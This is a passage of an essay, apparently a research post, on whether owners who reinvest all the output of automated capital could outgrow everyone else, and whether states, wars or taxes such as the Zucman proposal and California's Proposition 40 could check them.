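Latin America is the standard case against the idea that war reliably builds states. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that its governments fought few large wars with each other after independence and paid for them mostly with foreign loans and customs duties, so the wars left them in debt without building tax administrations. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* collects the conditions that scholars have proposed to explain such cases. Rivalry may build states only where they are already fairly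 capable, where people are willing to pool resources, or where money can decide the war. Paraguay lost its independence for a time after Argentina and Brazil defeated it in 1870, but most of its neighbors survived despite being weak, because competition has little to select on when all the competitors are weak in the same way.

### How often states died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so about half a percent of them died each year. If half of the states had been human-centered and had suffered all of the deaths, their number would at first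 have shrunk by about 1 percent a year, as fast as the share of an owner whose growth lags by one percentage point.

The real effect was probably much smaller, because the states that died were not so consistently of one type. An earlier statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. A state caught between two rivals was especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take it first. About half of the states that died violently later came back, often because their people had resisted, so conquerors did not always replace what those people wanted.

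The count leaves out many states that disappeared, however. Griffiths (2025) notes that most quantitative studies covering the nineteenth century include only about a tenth of the states that existed. Hundreds of the omitted states, mostly in Africa and Asia, had disappeared by the early twentieth century. Many fell to industrial empires with far better weapons, so they may be a closer guide to a world in which one country leads in AI than the European wars between fairly equal powers. But they fell because their opponents had industrialized first, not because they spent too much on their people.

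### What competition leaves to choice

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, made the argument about technology in general terms. Scholars disagree about whether societies shape their technologies or technologies shape societies, and Dafoe thinks both views can be right at different scales. A country has real choices about a particular machine over a few years. Over longer periods and across many countries, military and economic competition narrows those choices, because societies that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. He calls this military-economic adaptationism.

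On this account, a society's freedom to keep its customs depends on how much its rivals threaten it. Japan's rulers restricted firearms during more than two centuries of peace and near isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country adopted modern weapons within a few decades. A human-centered state could similarly keep any custom that barely reduces its power, and any custom at all while nobody threatens it.

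### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

States that looked after their people often did well in competition with other states because they needed those people. When Britain recruited for the South African War of 1899 to 1902, army doctors rejected a large proportion of the volunteers as unfit. Parliament provided for school meals in 1906, partly to make the next generation stronger. States also had reason to look after their people because people could leave. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* combines maps of European borders with the populations of 2,206 cities between 800 and 1850. It counts a state as successful if its cities grew, whether through immigration, more births or fewer deaths.

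Representative government could help as well. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, limits on a ruler's power reduce resistance to central taxation, so an ambitious ruler has a reason to accept them. In a related theory of democracy by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, landowning elites feared that voters would divide up their estates, which is easy to do without ruining the land. Industrial elites were less exposed to this, because a factory is harder to divide and its owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from educated workers and had more to fear from urban crowds and mass armies.

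In 2021, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used this theory to predict that automation would undermine democracy, as Trammell and Patel discuss. Nearly all states in the past five thousand years were dictatorships, and widespread democracy is only about two centuries old. Strikes and protests would lose their force if machines did the work and suppressed the crowds. A large class living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution, and elites would have less to gain from granting even moderate demands. Garfinkel put the chance that a much smaller fraction of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now at about 80%, if people and states still exist. A reader thought the estimate should stay closer to 50% until someone had studied how often two-century trends later reverse. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that modern democracy depends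 on unusual conditions that may not last.

Garfinkel's argument is mainly about what elites would want once they no longer needed anyone. It doesn't imply that a government that still cared about its citizens would lose to other states, but such a government would face a disadvantage that it doesn't face today. School meals now recover part of their cost by producing better workers and soldiers. After full automation, they would be pure consumption, like the spender's orchestra, and every government that provided them would give up some growth.

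### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might leave all others behind without invading anyone. Tom Davidson, the critic who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. The owners in the earlier examples grew at constant rates, so equally thrifty owners kept their shares. Davidson thinks that growth might instead speed up after full automation, because output could buy more machines and more machine researchers, which would raise output further. In a simple version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

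$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}.$$

Suppose one country produces 60 percent of world output and grows by 6 percent a year at first, while the rest of the world produces 40 percent and grows by 4 percent. The leader's share rises to 69 percent after ten years and to 86 percent after fifteen. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite within seventeen years, which physical limits would prevent.

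When a country's growth rate rises with its output, the largest country pulls away, and that country could be human-centered. If the growth rate is proportional to both output and the fraction of output invested, a country with 60 percent of total output stays ahead as long as the fraction it invests is more than two thirds of the fraction the others invest. If growth rates were constant, it would eventually lose its lead by investing even a slightly smaller fraction than the others. When growth accelerates, an early lead therefore matters more than a high investment rate, at least until growth slows down.

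Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind, because otherwise the other countries, if they traded with each other, would form a larger economy and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but he thinks the country that leads in AI could pass half. Britain's share increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already exceed half.

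Davidson is least sure about copying, which is easier than invention. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had already developed. An American AI company might also earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales. It might do so if it cared about its share of world output, but not if it only wanted its people to be rich. Davidson thinks an attempt to block such sales would most likely come from a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs might also try.

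A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder. If AIs in a data center do the research, no human researcher knows the secrets and no human spy can join the team. On this view, even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless the others attacked it or cut off its trade.

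Potential winners might hold back from excluding others because they could be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal parties excluded the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country, since its government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

He also considers a company with $1 trillion of machines that double every month. After nine months, it would own $512 trillion of them, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But he estimated that doubling would at first take about a year, and he judged this outcome unlikely, though he later came to think it more plausible. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

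Most poor countries would fall behind in any of these cases. Trammell and Patel point out that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because imported equipment makes their underused workers much more productive. Full automation would remove that advantage. The country that attracted the most capital could also become too large for the others to punish with sanctions, which would make a worldwide tax on capital harder to enforce.

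### The United States and China

The American government expects AI to widen the economic gaps between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from historians' name for the period when Western Europe pulled far ahead of China. Its *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years, and expects generative AI to start a new wave of economic change. Both quote President Trump's promise that "America is going to win" the AI race. In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025, it also proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI.

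Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks. Reporting accidents would not slow either country's growth, and a few days later Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Neither the United States nor China currently runs its economy for war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that military spending in 2024 was 3.4 percent of output in the United States, 1.7 percent in China and 2.5 percent worldwide. Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival, spent about 34 percent. A state can fall behind by devoting too much to power as well as too little. The Soviet Union spent perhaps 15 to 17 percent in the 1980s, by American estimates, and lost its rivalry with the United States, which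 spent about 6 percent.

Investment differs more, at about 40 percent of output in China and a fifth in the United States. While workers are scarce, falling returns to capital keep this gap from steadily widening the difference in growth. But suppose that machines did all the work, capital earned 30 percent a year in both countries, and each kept investing its current fraction of income. China would grow by 12 percent a year and the United States by 6. If they started with equal output, the American share of the combined total would fall to a tenth in about 37 years. If each country consumed whatever it didn't invest, Americans would consume more in total than the Chinese for only about the first five years.

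### Nuclear weapons and the rule against conquest

Being outgrown is most dangerous if the larger state can then take what it wants. Since 1945, states have rarely conquered other recognized states. One exception was North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975, but an American-led alliance reversed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter. Fazal also credits fear of nuclear war and trade that gave countries access to resources without fighting.

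Two findings raise doubts about some of these causes. Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* finds that conquests accepted by other states had already become rare by 1921, long before nuclear weapons. According to a summary of Douglas Lemke's work by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), death rates after 1945 seem to have fallen more for unrecognized territories, such as those held by rebels, than for sovereign states, which is odd if the norm works mainly by protecting recognized borders.

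The norm also needs someone to enforce it. Fazal warned in *State Death* that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the most serious recent challenge to the norm, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Revisionism reconsidered* suggests that the second Trump administration seems willing to change borders too. If the country that enforces the norm also leads in AI, nobody else could enforce the norm against it.

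Nuclear weapons protect a state more directly, and they make relative size matter less. A conventional army has to match its rival's, but a nuclear state can deter an invasion by being able to destroy a few of the invader's cities. The cost of that ability doesn't rise with the invader's wealth, so it resembles the spender's fixed yearly bill. North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous. This protection would weaken if a much richer state learned to intercept missiles or find every submarine. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and must rely on allies or the norm.

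Neither the rule against conquest nor nuclear weapons stop a country from outgrowing the others. Growth doesn't break the rule, and a nuclear arsenal protects the leader from rivals who might want to attack while they still can. Davidson's analysis leaves out such attacks, though they may be the first thing a state falling behind would consider.

A country could also make its lead permanent by expanding into space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that captured much of the rest would have resources that no rival on Earth could match. If each country took a part of space in proportion to its economy, a country with 90 percent of world output would keep roughly that share even after the others had caught up in technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to use what they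 find there. An American law of 2015 lets companies own the resources they extract.

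## Evidence on whether majorities can tax or restrain the fastest-growing owners

A government can tax its own richest citizens, although no one can tax a country that outgrows its neighbors. Suppose two owners each earn 30 percent a year on their wealth. One spends half of her return, so her wealth grows by 15 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything, so his grows by 30 percent. If the government takes 15 percent of what he owned at the start of each year, his wealth also grows by 15 percent, and their shares stay the same. The yearly wealth tax rate that keeps their shares steady is therefore the difference between their growth rates.

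That rate rises with the return. If both owners earned 10 percent, a 5 percent wealth tax would be enough, but if they earned 100 percent, the tax would have to be 50 percent. The tax has to take half of his return because she spends half of hers. If growth sped up, a tax set as a fraction of investment returns would keep working, while a fixed percentage of wealth would soon be too low.

These rates assume that only the reinvestor pays the tax. If both owners paid 15 percent of their wealth, each would have a 15 percent return left to spend or save. She would spend half of that, so his wealth would still grow 7.5 points a year faster than hers, though the gap would be smaller than with no tax.

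The government can use a lower rate if it gives the money to the spender and she invests it. When they own equal amounts, a 7.5 percent tax on him is enough to keep her share from shrinking. When she owns only a tenth of their combined wealth, the rate falls to 1.5 percent, because 1.5 percent of his fortune is 13.5 percent of hers. A low tax can therefore keep a small share from shrinking further, even when returns are very high. If she spent half of what the government gave her, the 1.5 percent rate would have to rise to about 2.7 percent.

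### Taxes that miss an owner who never spends

Many economists prefer taxing consumption to taxing saving, because taxing saving discourages people from building the machines that make everyone richer. Trammell and Patel note that in a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would not distort anyone's choices about when to spend. But they concede that in the long run a few owners would still end up with all the capital. The tax falls only on spending, so an owner who reinvests everything pays nothing.

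Trammell and Patel argue that, to stop concentration, expected future taxes must be a larger share of a person's wealth the richer that person is. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. They also say that progressive taxes on capital income and on consumption would have roughly the same effect, since people eventually consume every dollar they invest. That assumption holds for an owner who is saving for a hospital but not for one who wants only growth. Even the owner saving for a hospital could wait for a government that taxed consumption less, and an AI could wait for centuries on her behalf.

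Taxing capital slows growth more as automation increases. When machines can do all the work, growth depends directly on saving, so a tax that reduces saving permanently slows the whole economy. Trammell and Patel would accept this to limit inequality. They also think redistribution might become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard, and because voters tend to think inherited fortunes are less deserved than wages.

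They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps by giving every child some capital at birth. Parents seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax probably discourages saving less than other taxes on capital. But it is collected only once a generation. At a 30 percent return, thirty years of compounding would leave the reinvestor about 40 times as rich as a spender who started with the same wealth, so the government would have to take more than 97 percent of his estate to reduce it to the size of her fortune. The tax would raise nothing from an owner who did not die, or from a trust that passed to no heir.

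A minimum spending rule would narrow the difference in reinvestment that lets one owner outgrow the other. If every owner had to spend 15 percent of their wealth a year, the reinvestor would grow no faster than the spender at a 30 percent return. The 5 percent minimum for American foundations would still let him grow ten percentage points faster each year. Politicians might find such a rule easier to pass because they need not call it a tax. Trammell and Patel also consider the opposite rule, a cap on spending, because in an economy without wages a family that spent all its capital could never earn it back.

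Land taxes avoid many of these difficulties, because an owner can't move land abroad or stop producing it. But a landlord would abandon a field if the tax exceeded the rent, so land taxes can't raise more than natural resources earn, which is about 5 percent of world income. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that cities could collect more on land that is valuable because people want to live near each other. If resources eventually earn most of the world's income, land taxes could raise a great deal, but by then the reinvestor might own most of the land.

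### Taxing an owner as one harvests a forest

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out a tax for an economy in which most output never reaches human consumers. They prefer consumption taxes while people still do most of the spending, but they also model an AI that owns all the capital and reinvests most of what it produces. They have AI systems with their own goals in mind, but say the model also covers an industry owned by a few people who have almost everything they want and reinvest the rest. An owner who reinvests for growth fits this description even if his AI is perfectly obedient.

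Each year, the owner spends a little on its own purposes and the government takes a fraction $\tau$ of what is left. People live on the tax, and the remainder becomes next year's capital. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later, like cutting more trees from a growing forest. Let $\beta$ be the weight people give to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the best tax maximizes

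$$\frac{\ln \tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta\,\ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The first term is the gain from a larger harvest every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best rate is $\tau = 1-\beta$, people's discount rate, which is about 4 percent a year and doesn't depend on how fast the capital grows.

This tax applies to the whole stock of wealth, not only the income from it, and its rate is much lower than the one that would hold shares steady. At a 30 percent return, a reinvestor who paid it would still grow by almost 25 percent a year, compared with the spender's 15. Korinek and Lockwood look for the way to give people the most consumption over time, and in their model nobody objects to the owner's fortune growing as long as tax revenue continues.

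The answer changes if extra money loses its value to people faster as they get richer. With a $\theta$ of 2 from the savings model, the best tax rate is about 11 percent if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, and about 14 percent if it grows by 30 percent. The reinvestor's fortune would then grow by less than 12 percent a year, so he would lose ground to the spender. People who expect to be far richer later want more of the money now, so fast growth can justify a tax that also stops selection, though that isn't its purpose.

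Governments could also become owners. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public funds that hold shares in AI companies, and schemes that give every citizen a stake. A public fund that earned the same return as the reinvestor and saved all of it would keep pace with him without taxing anyone. If it paid out 4 percent of its wealth a year, its annual growth rate would be about four percentage points lower than his.

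A single unexpected tax on existing wealth would also cause little distortion, since nobody can go back and save less. Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because owners would fear that the government would do it again.

### Leaving, and refusing to save

Wealth can leave a country before a tax takes effect. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. He leaves his existing factories where they are but builds every new one in the other country. At a 5 percent return, he has twice as much capital in the low-tax country after about a decade, and at 100 percent, within a year.

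Faster depreciation lets investors move capital out of a high-tax country sooner, because they can let old machines wear out and replace them abroad. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose about 30 percent of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that capital in general used to lose. Factories today need skilled workers nearby, which keeps most investment out of small tax havens, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

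A tax on people is harder to escape by building abroad than a tax on factories. If France taxes everything its residents own worldwide, a resident can't escape the tax by building a factory in Ireland unless he hides it or leaves France too. Governments have become better at finding hidden wealth. A 2010 American law threatened a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, and since 2008 it has taxed many rich people who renounce citizenship as if they had sold everything they owned.

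The threat works because the American market is much larger than Switzerland's. It would fail against a tax haven that had outgrown the rest of the world. Trammell and Patel hope AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

The best existing example of such cooperation is the agreement of October 2021, in which more than 130 countries accepted a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies. It showed that governments can stop undercutting each other, at least up to a point. In June 2025, after Congress had considered retaliatory taxes, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned companies from its main provisions. The first country whose companies were exempted was therefore the one where the largest AI companies are based. Even without the exemption, the tax would do little about selection, since it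 reduces the spender's return as much as the reinvestor's.

Albrecht argues that even perfect cooperation would fail, because people can avoid a tax on saving by not saving. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half, they will finance only projects that earn at least 8 percent before tax. Other projects won't be built, so workers will have fewer machines to work with and their wages will fall. He thinks workers would pay for the tax during a long transition in which they still earn wages, because the conditions that let capital multiply quickly would also make it shrink quickly under a tax.

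The objection that taxing capital discourages saving and so lowers wages is strong when the tax is meant to help workers, but weaker when it is meant to slow selection. An owner who responds by spending the money has stopped being a growth maximizer, while one who wants only growth keeps saving, and paying the tax, however low the return. The tax would hurt wages mainly by discouraging ordinary savers, and a government could limit that damage by exempting all but the largest fortunes. Such a tax would work only if the largest owners couldn't leave the government's jurisdiction.

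### Wealth taxes, war and confiscation

Majorities have taxed wealth for more than a century, mostly at low rates. According to the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, twelve of its members taxed net wealth yearly in 1990 and only four did in 2017. Top rates rarely exceeded about 3 percent, and many laws exempted the assets of the richest people. In 2018 France replaced its general wealth tax with a tax on real estate alone. The old tax had exempted many founders' shares in their own companies, the kind of wealth a growth maximizer holds.

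Other countries have kept their wealth taxes. Norway has had one since 1892. After it raised the top rate to 1.1 percent in 2022, dozens of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland, which also taxes wealth but where their total tax bill is often lower. Norway made leaving more expensive, and in 2025 voters re-elected a Labour government that had defended the tax. So a majority can keep a wealth tax despite departures, at least when the rate is too low to affect selection much.

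Democracies have sometimes taxed income much more heavily. In the late 1970s Britain's top rate on investment income was 98 percent, which in principle would have almost completely stopped the reinvestor's growth. But a company could keep its profits and let its shares rise in value, and the tax on such gains was only 30 percent. An owner who didn't need cash had little reason to take dividends. Margaret Thatcher's government cut the 98 percent rate within weeks of taking office in 1979.

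The largest reductions in inequality came with catastrophes. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues have ever substantially reduced inequality of income and wealth. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1 percent fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945, as bombing destroyed factories and the government controlled rents, dividends and wages. Under the postwar American occupation, Japan imposed a one-time tax of 25 to 90 percent on large fortunes.

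Rapid growth weakened West Germany's postwar wealth levy because the amount owed was fixed. A 1952 law took half of the wealth people had held in 1948 but let them pay over thirty years. The economy then grew so quickly that most owners could pay out of income. The reinvestor could do the same under any tax that fixed his debt in advance.

Scheidel's claim is about the past, and peaceful reforms may have achieved more than he allows. Sweden became one of the most equal countries in the world without fighting in either world war, though he attributes part of this to the threat of war. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around wars fought with mass armies. Voters accepted that the rich should contribute money when poor men were giving their lives, an argument that would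 not apply to a war fought by machines.

States have also confiscated the property of fast-growing owners. Medieval monasteries resembled the accumulating trusts that Patel imagined, since they received land and had no heirs to divide it. In 1279 Edward I forbade English landowners to give land to the Church, but his officials came to sell licenses that allowed it. Henry VIII ended the monasteries' accumulation between 1536 and 1540 by closing them and seizing their estates. Much of the land then went to nobles and gentry, so the confiscation moved wealth from one small group of owners to another.

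In the twentieth century, communist governments in Russia and China took nearly all private productive property, and many poorer countries nationalized foreign oil fields and mines. These nationalizations peaked in the mid-1970s and had become rare by the late 1980s, as governments competed to attract investment. Oil fields were easy to seize because companies couldn't move them. Data centers and robot factories are also hard to move, but they lose value in a few years, and an owner who expects a seizure won't replace them.

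Legal restraint can also fail by dividing a company without limiting its owner's wealth. The Supreme Court broke John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911. He kept shares in all of them, and he became richer than before as their prices rose.

### The votes in France and California

France recently came close to adopting a tax on its very richest households. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that about 1,800 households pay at least 2 percent of their wealth each year, counting the taxes they already pay. In February 2025 the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, passed the plan by 116 votes to 39, according to Entrevue's *La « taxe Zucman » adoptée à l’Assemblée*, but the Senate then rejected it. That October the Assembly voted the plan down by 228 to 172, as Blick's *La France rejette la taxe Zucman proposée par la gauche* reports. It also rejected, by almost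 the same margin, a version that exempted innovative and family businesses.

Parliament did approve a new tax on holding companies that rich families use to shelter income, but only after weakening it so much that the expected revenue fell from €1 billion to €100 million, according to Linternaute's *Budget de l'Etat 2026* (2026). Boursorama's *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"* (2026) reports that the Assembly rejected the Zucman tax again in October 2026, along with proposals to bring back the old wealth tax.

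The French debate was also about which wealth to tax. Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026) reports that Philippe Juvin, who led on the budget in the Assembly, objected that the old tax would miss the largest fortunes because it exempted business shares, but that taxing those shares would kill innovation. Selection among owners operates through business shares, so exempting them to protect investment also protects the owners who grow by reinvesting.

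During the 2025 debate, the Socialist leader Boris Vallaud said that the 500 largest French fortunes had risen from 6 percent of yearly output in 1993 to 43 percent. If so, they grew about 6 percent a year faster than the economy, and a 2 percent tax would have offset only about a third of that gap. But the list's members change, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast any one family's fortune grew. The budget minister replied that the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent had fallen slightly since 2023, but that group is far larger than the one Vallaud described.

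In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The measure would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. Opponents spent $378 million, while supporters raised $33.5 million.

The tax applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026. *The ‘Avengers’ won* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date and gave $102 million to the campaign against the measure. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that departing billionaires had taken about $540 billion, or 30 percent of the wealth the state could have taxed. The study estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected. The departures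 alone would explain less than half of that shortfall. Acemoglu and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax anyway, noting that venture investment in California had increased since the proposal appeared.

Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the tax, as did the state's main teachers' union and medical association, and many opponents argued that a national tax would work better. Supporters were outspent ten to one but still won 47 percent of the vote, and a swing of three points would have reversed the result. But voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans retroactive taxes and new taxes on financial assets and business interests. Legislators can't override it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, so only another ballot measure could.

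Taxes on high incomes did much better. WFTV reports that voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted a higher rate on such incomes, and California extended an increase on incomes above about $371,000. These taxes apply in full to a surgeon who earns $2 million, but a founder whose shares gain $2 billion owes nothing on the gain until he sells some. The economists who backed Proposition 40 calculated that between 2019 and 2025 billionaires' wealth grew by $1.4 trillion and their California income tax came to 1.6 percent of that gain. Voters have therefore been more willing to approve the taxes that have the least effect on selection among owners.

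The table shows how much various taxes would slow the growth of a reinvestor who earned 30 percent a year and could not avoid them. Taxes would have to cut his annual growth rate by 15 percentage points to hold his share steady against the spender's.

| Tax | Reduction in his yearly growth |
|---|---|
| California's proposal, 5% of wealth once | None after the first year; it undoes about five months of his lead |
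| French proposal, 2% of wealth a year | Up to 2 points |
| Inheritance tax of 40% every thirty years | About 2 points |
| Minimum tax of 15% on company profits | 4.5 points, though the spender's growth would also fall, by 2.25 points |
| Harvesting tax, 4% of wealth a year | About 5 points |
| Britain's 98% rate, if it had covered all his gains | More than 29 points |

### Why the rich ever agreed to pay

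Acemoglu and Robinson theorize that elites let majorities tax them to avoid revolution. Because the threat of revolt is only occasional, a frightened elite can promise to share its wealth, but people know it may break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise more credible, because they can then set the taxes themselves. When Earl Grey proposed extending the British vote in 1831, he told Parliament that he meant to prevent a revolution.

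In a simple version of their model, the rich receive a fraction $a$ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a fraction $\mu$ of the economy and give the rest to the poor. Revolt pays if $a$ is greater than $\mu$. If the revolt succeeds only with probability $p$, and failure leaves the rebels with nothing, it pays when

$$p\,(1-\mu) > 1-a.$$

Suppose revolution would destroy a fifth of the economy. If the rich receive 40 percent of income, people gain on average by revolting only if they are more than 75 percent likely to win. If the rich receive 99 percent, a chance above 1.25 percent is enough. By raising the rich's share of income, automation makes revolt more tempting, but it also makes success less likely. To prevent a revolt with a 2 percent chance of success, the rich would have to leave everyone else with 1.6 percent of income. In a vastly larger economy, that would make people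 very comfortable, but it would hardly slow the reinvestor's growth.

Machines could push a revolution's chance of success close to zero. Revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers changed sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in February 1917 after officers ordered it to fire on demonstrators. Obedient AI would not change sides, so the obedience that protects owners from their machines would also protect them from the public. It would protect the public only if the machines obeyed an elected government rather than the owners.

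Trammell and Patel suggest that the power to disrupt, which AI might spread more widely, could replace the power of workers and soldiers. They compare the change to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get from the gym. In a comment on their essay, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied that a biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. He argued that if such threats did work, governments would have a reason to keep people few and closely confined, and that AI could help police identify rebels before they acted.

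The first of these objections is somewhat weaker when the machines have human owners, because the reinvestor and his children can catch a disease. But he could isolate himself more easily than most people, and a plague would also kill the spender and her patients. The objection about control is harder to answer. A government that feared any citizen might build such a weapon would watch everyone, and the same surveillance would expose people who were only organizing a strike or a campaign for higher taxes.

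Elections work as long as officials and machines enforce the results. In California, the majority chose not to tax the largest fortunes, and none of the votes there or in France shows that a majority tried to tax them and was unable to. Timing matters more than it would for an ordinary tax, because once the fastest-growing owners control the police and the army, a majority that changes its mind may have no way to act on it.

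### Forbidding owners who want only growth

A government could also prevent such owners from arising instead of taxing them. Carlsmith considers this option for power maximizers, since no agreement can satisfy someone who wants growth for its own sake. A government could forbid people to create AIs with such values, or limit how fast anyone may expand into space, multiply or build up weapons. A narrow ban would leave other people free to live as they liked.

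Such a ban is hard to write for human owners because someone who plans to build a hospital in fifty years will, for decades, give her AI the same instruction as someone who has no plan at all. Inspectors could read the instructions given to an obedient AI, but an owner could state a purpose he never intended to carry out. A rule about conduct, such as a minimum rate of spending, avoids having to judge motives, but it would force the hospital's founder to spend early because it treats both owners alike.

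Few owners are pure growth maximizers, but an owner who values expansion slightly more than his neighbors do will gradually outgrow them. If an authority banned only pure maximizers, selection would still favor whoever came closest to the limit. The authority would also have to watch for owners who later came to value growth more, and for companies, foundations and government departments that behaved the same way.

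An authority able to do all this could also stop people from doing almost anything else. Carlsmith, who thinks the best futures probably require some such limits, compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Supporters of central control tend to picture the version they would like best, but they may get tyranny, incompetence or a world that no longer changes. The men who closed the monasteries did not mainly want to relieve the poor. The guilds that limited competition in European towns also kept out newcomers with better ideas.

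Taxes strong enough to stop selection raise the same danger. If the government collected 15 percent of the reinvestor's wealth every year and invested the money at the same 30 percent return, then after ten years it would own about 55 percent of the combined wealth of the government, the reinvestor and the spender. It could avoid this by paying out the money as it came in, but officials would then have to resist the argument the spender faced, that they could always build a larger hospital by waiting another year.
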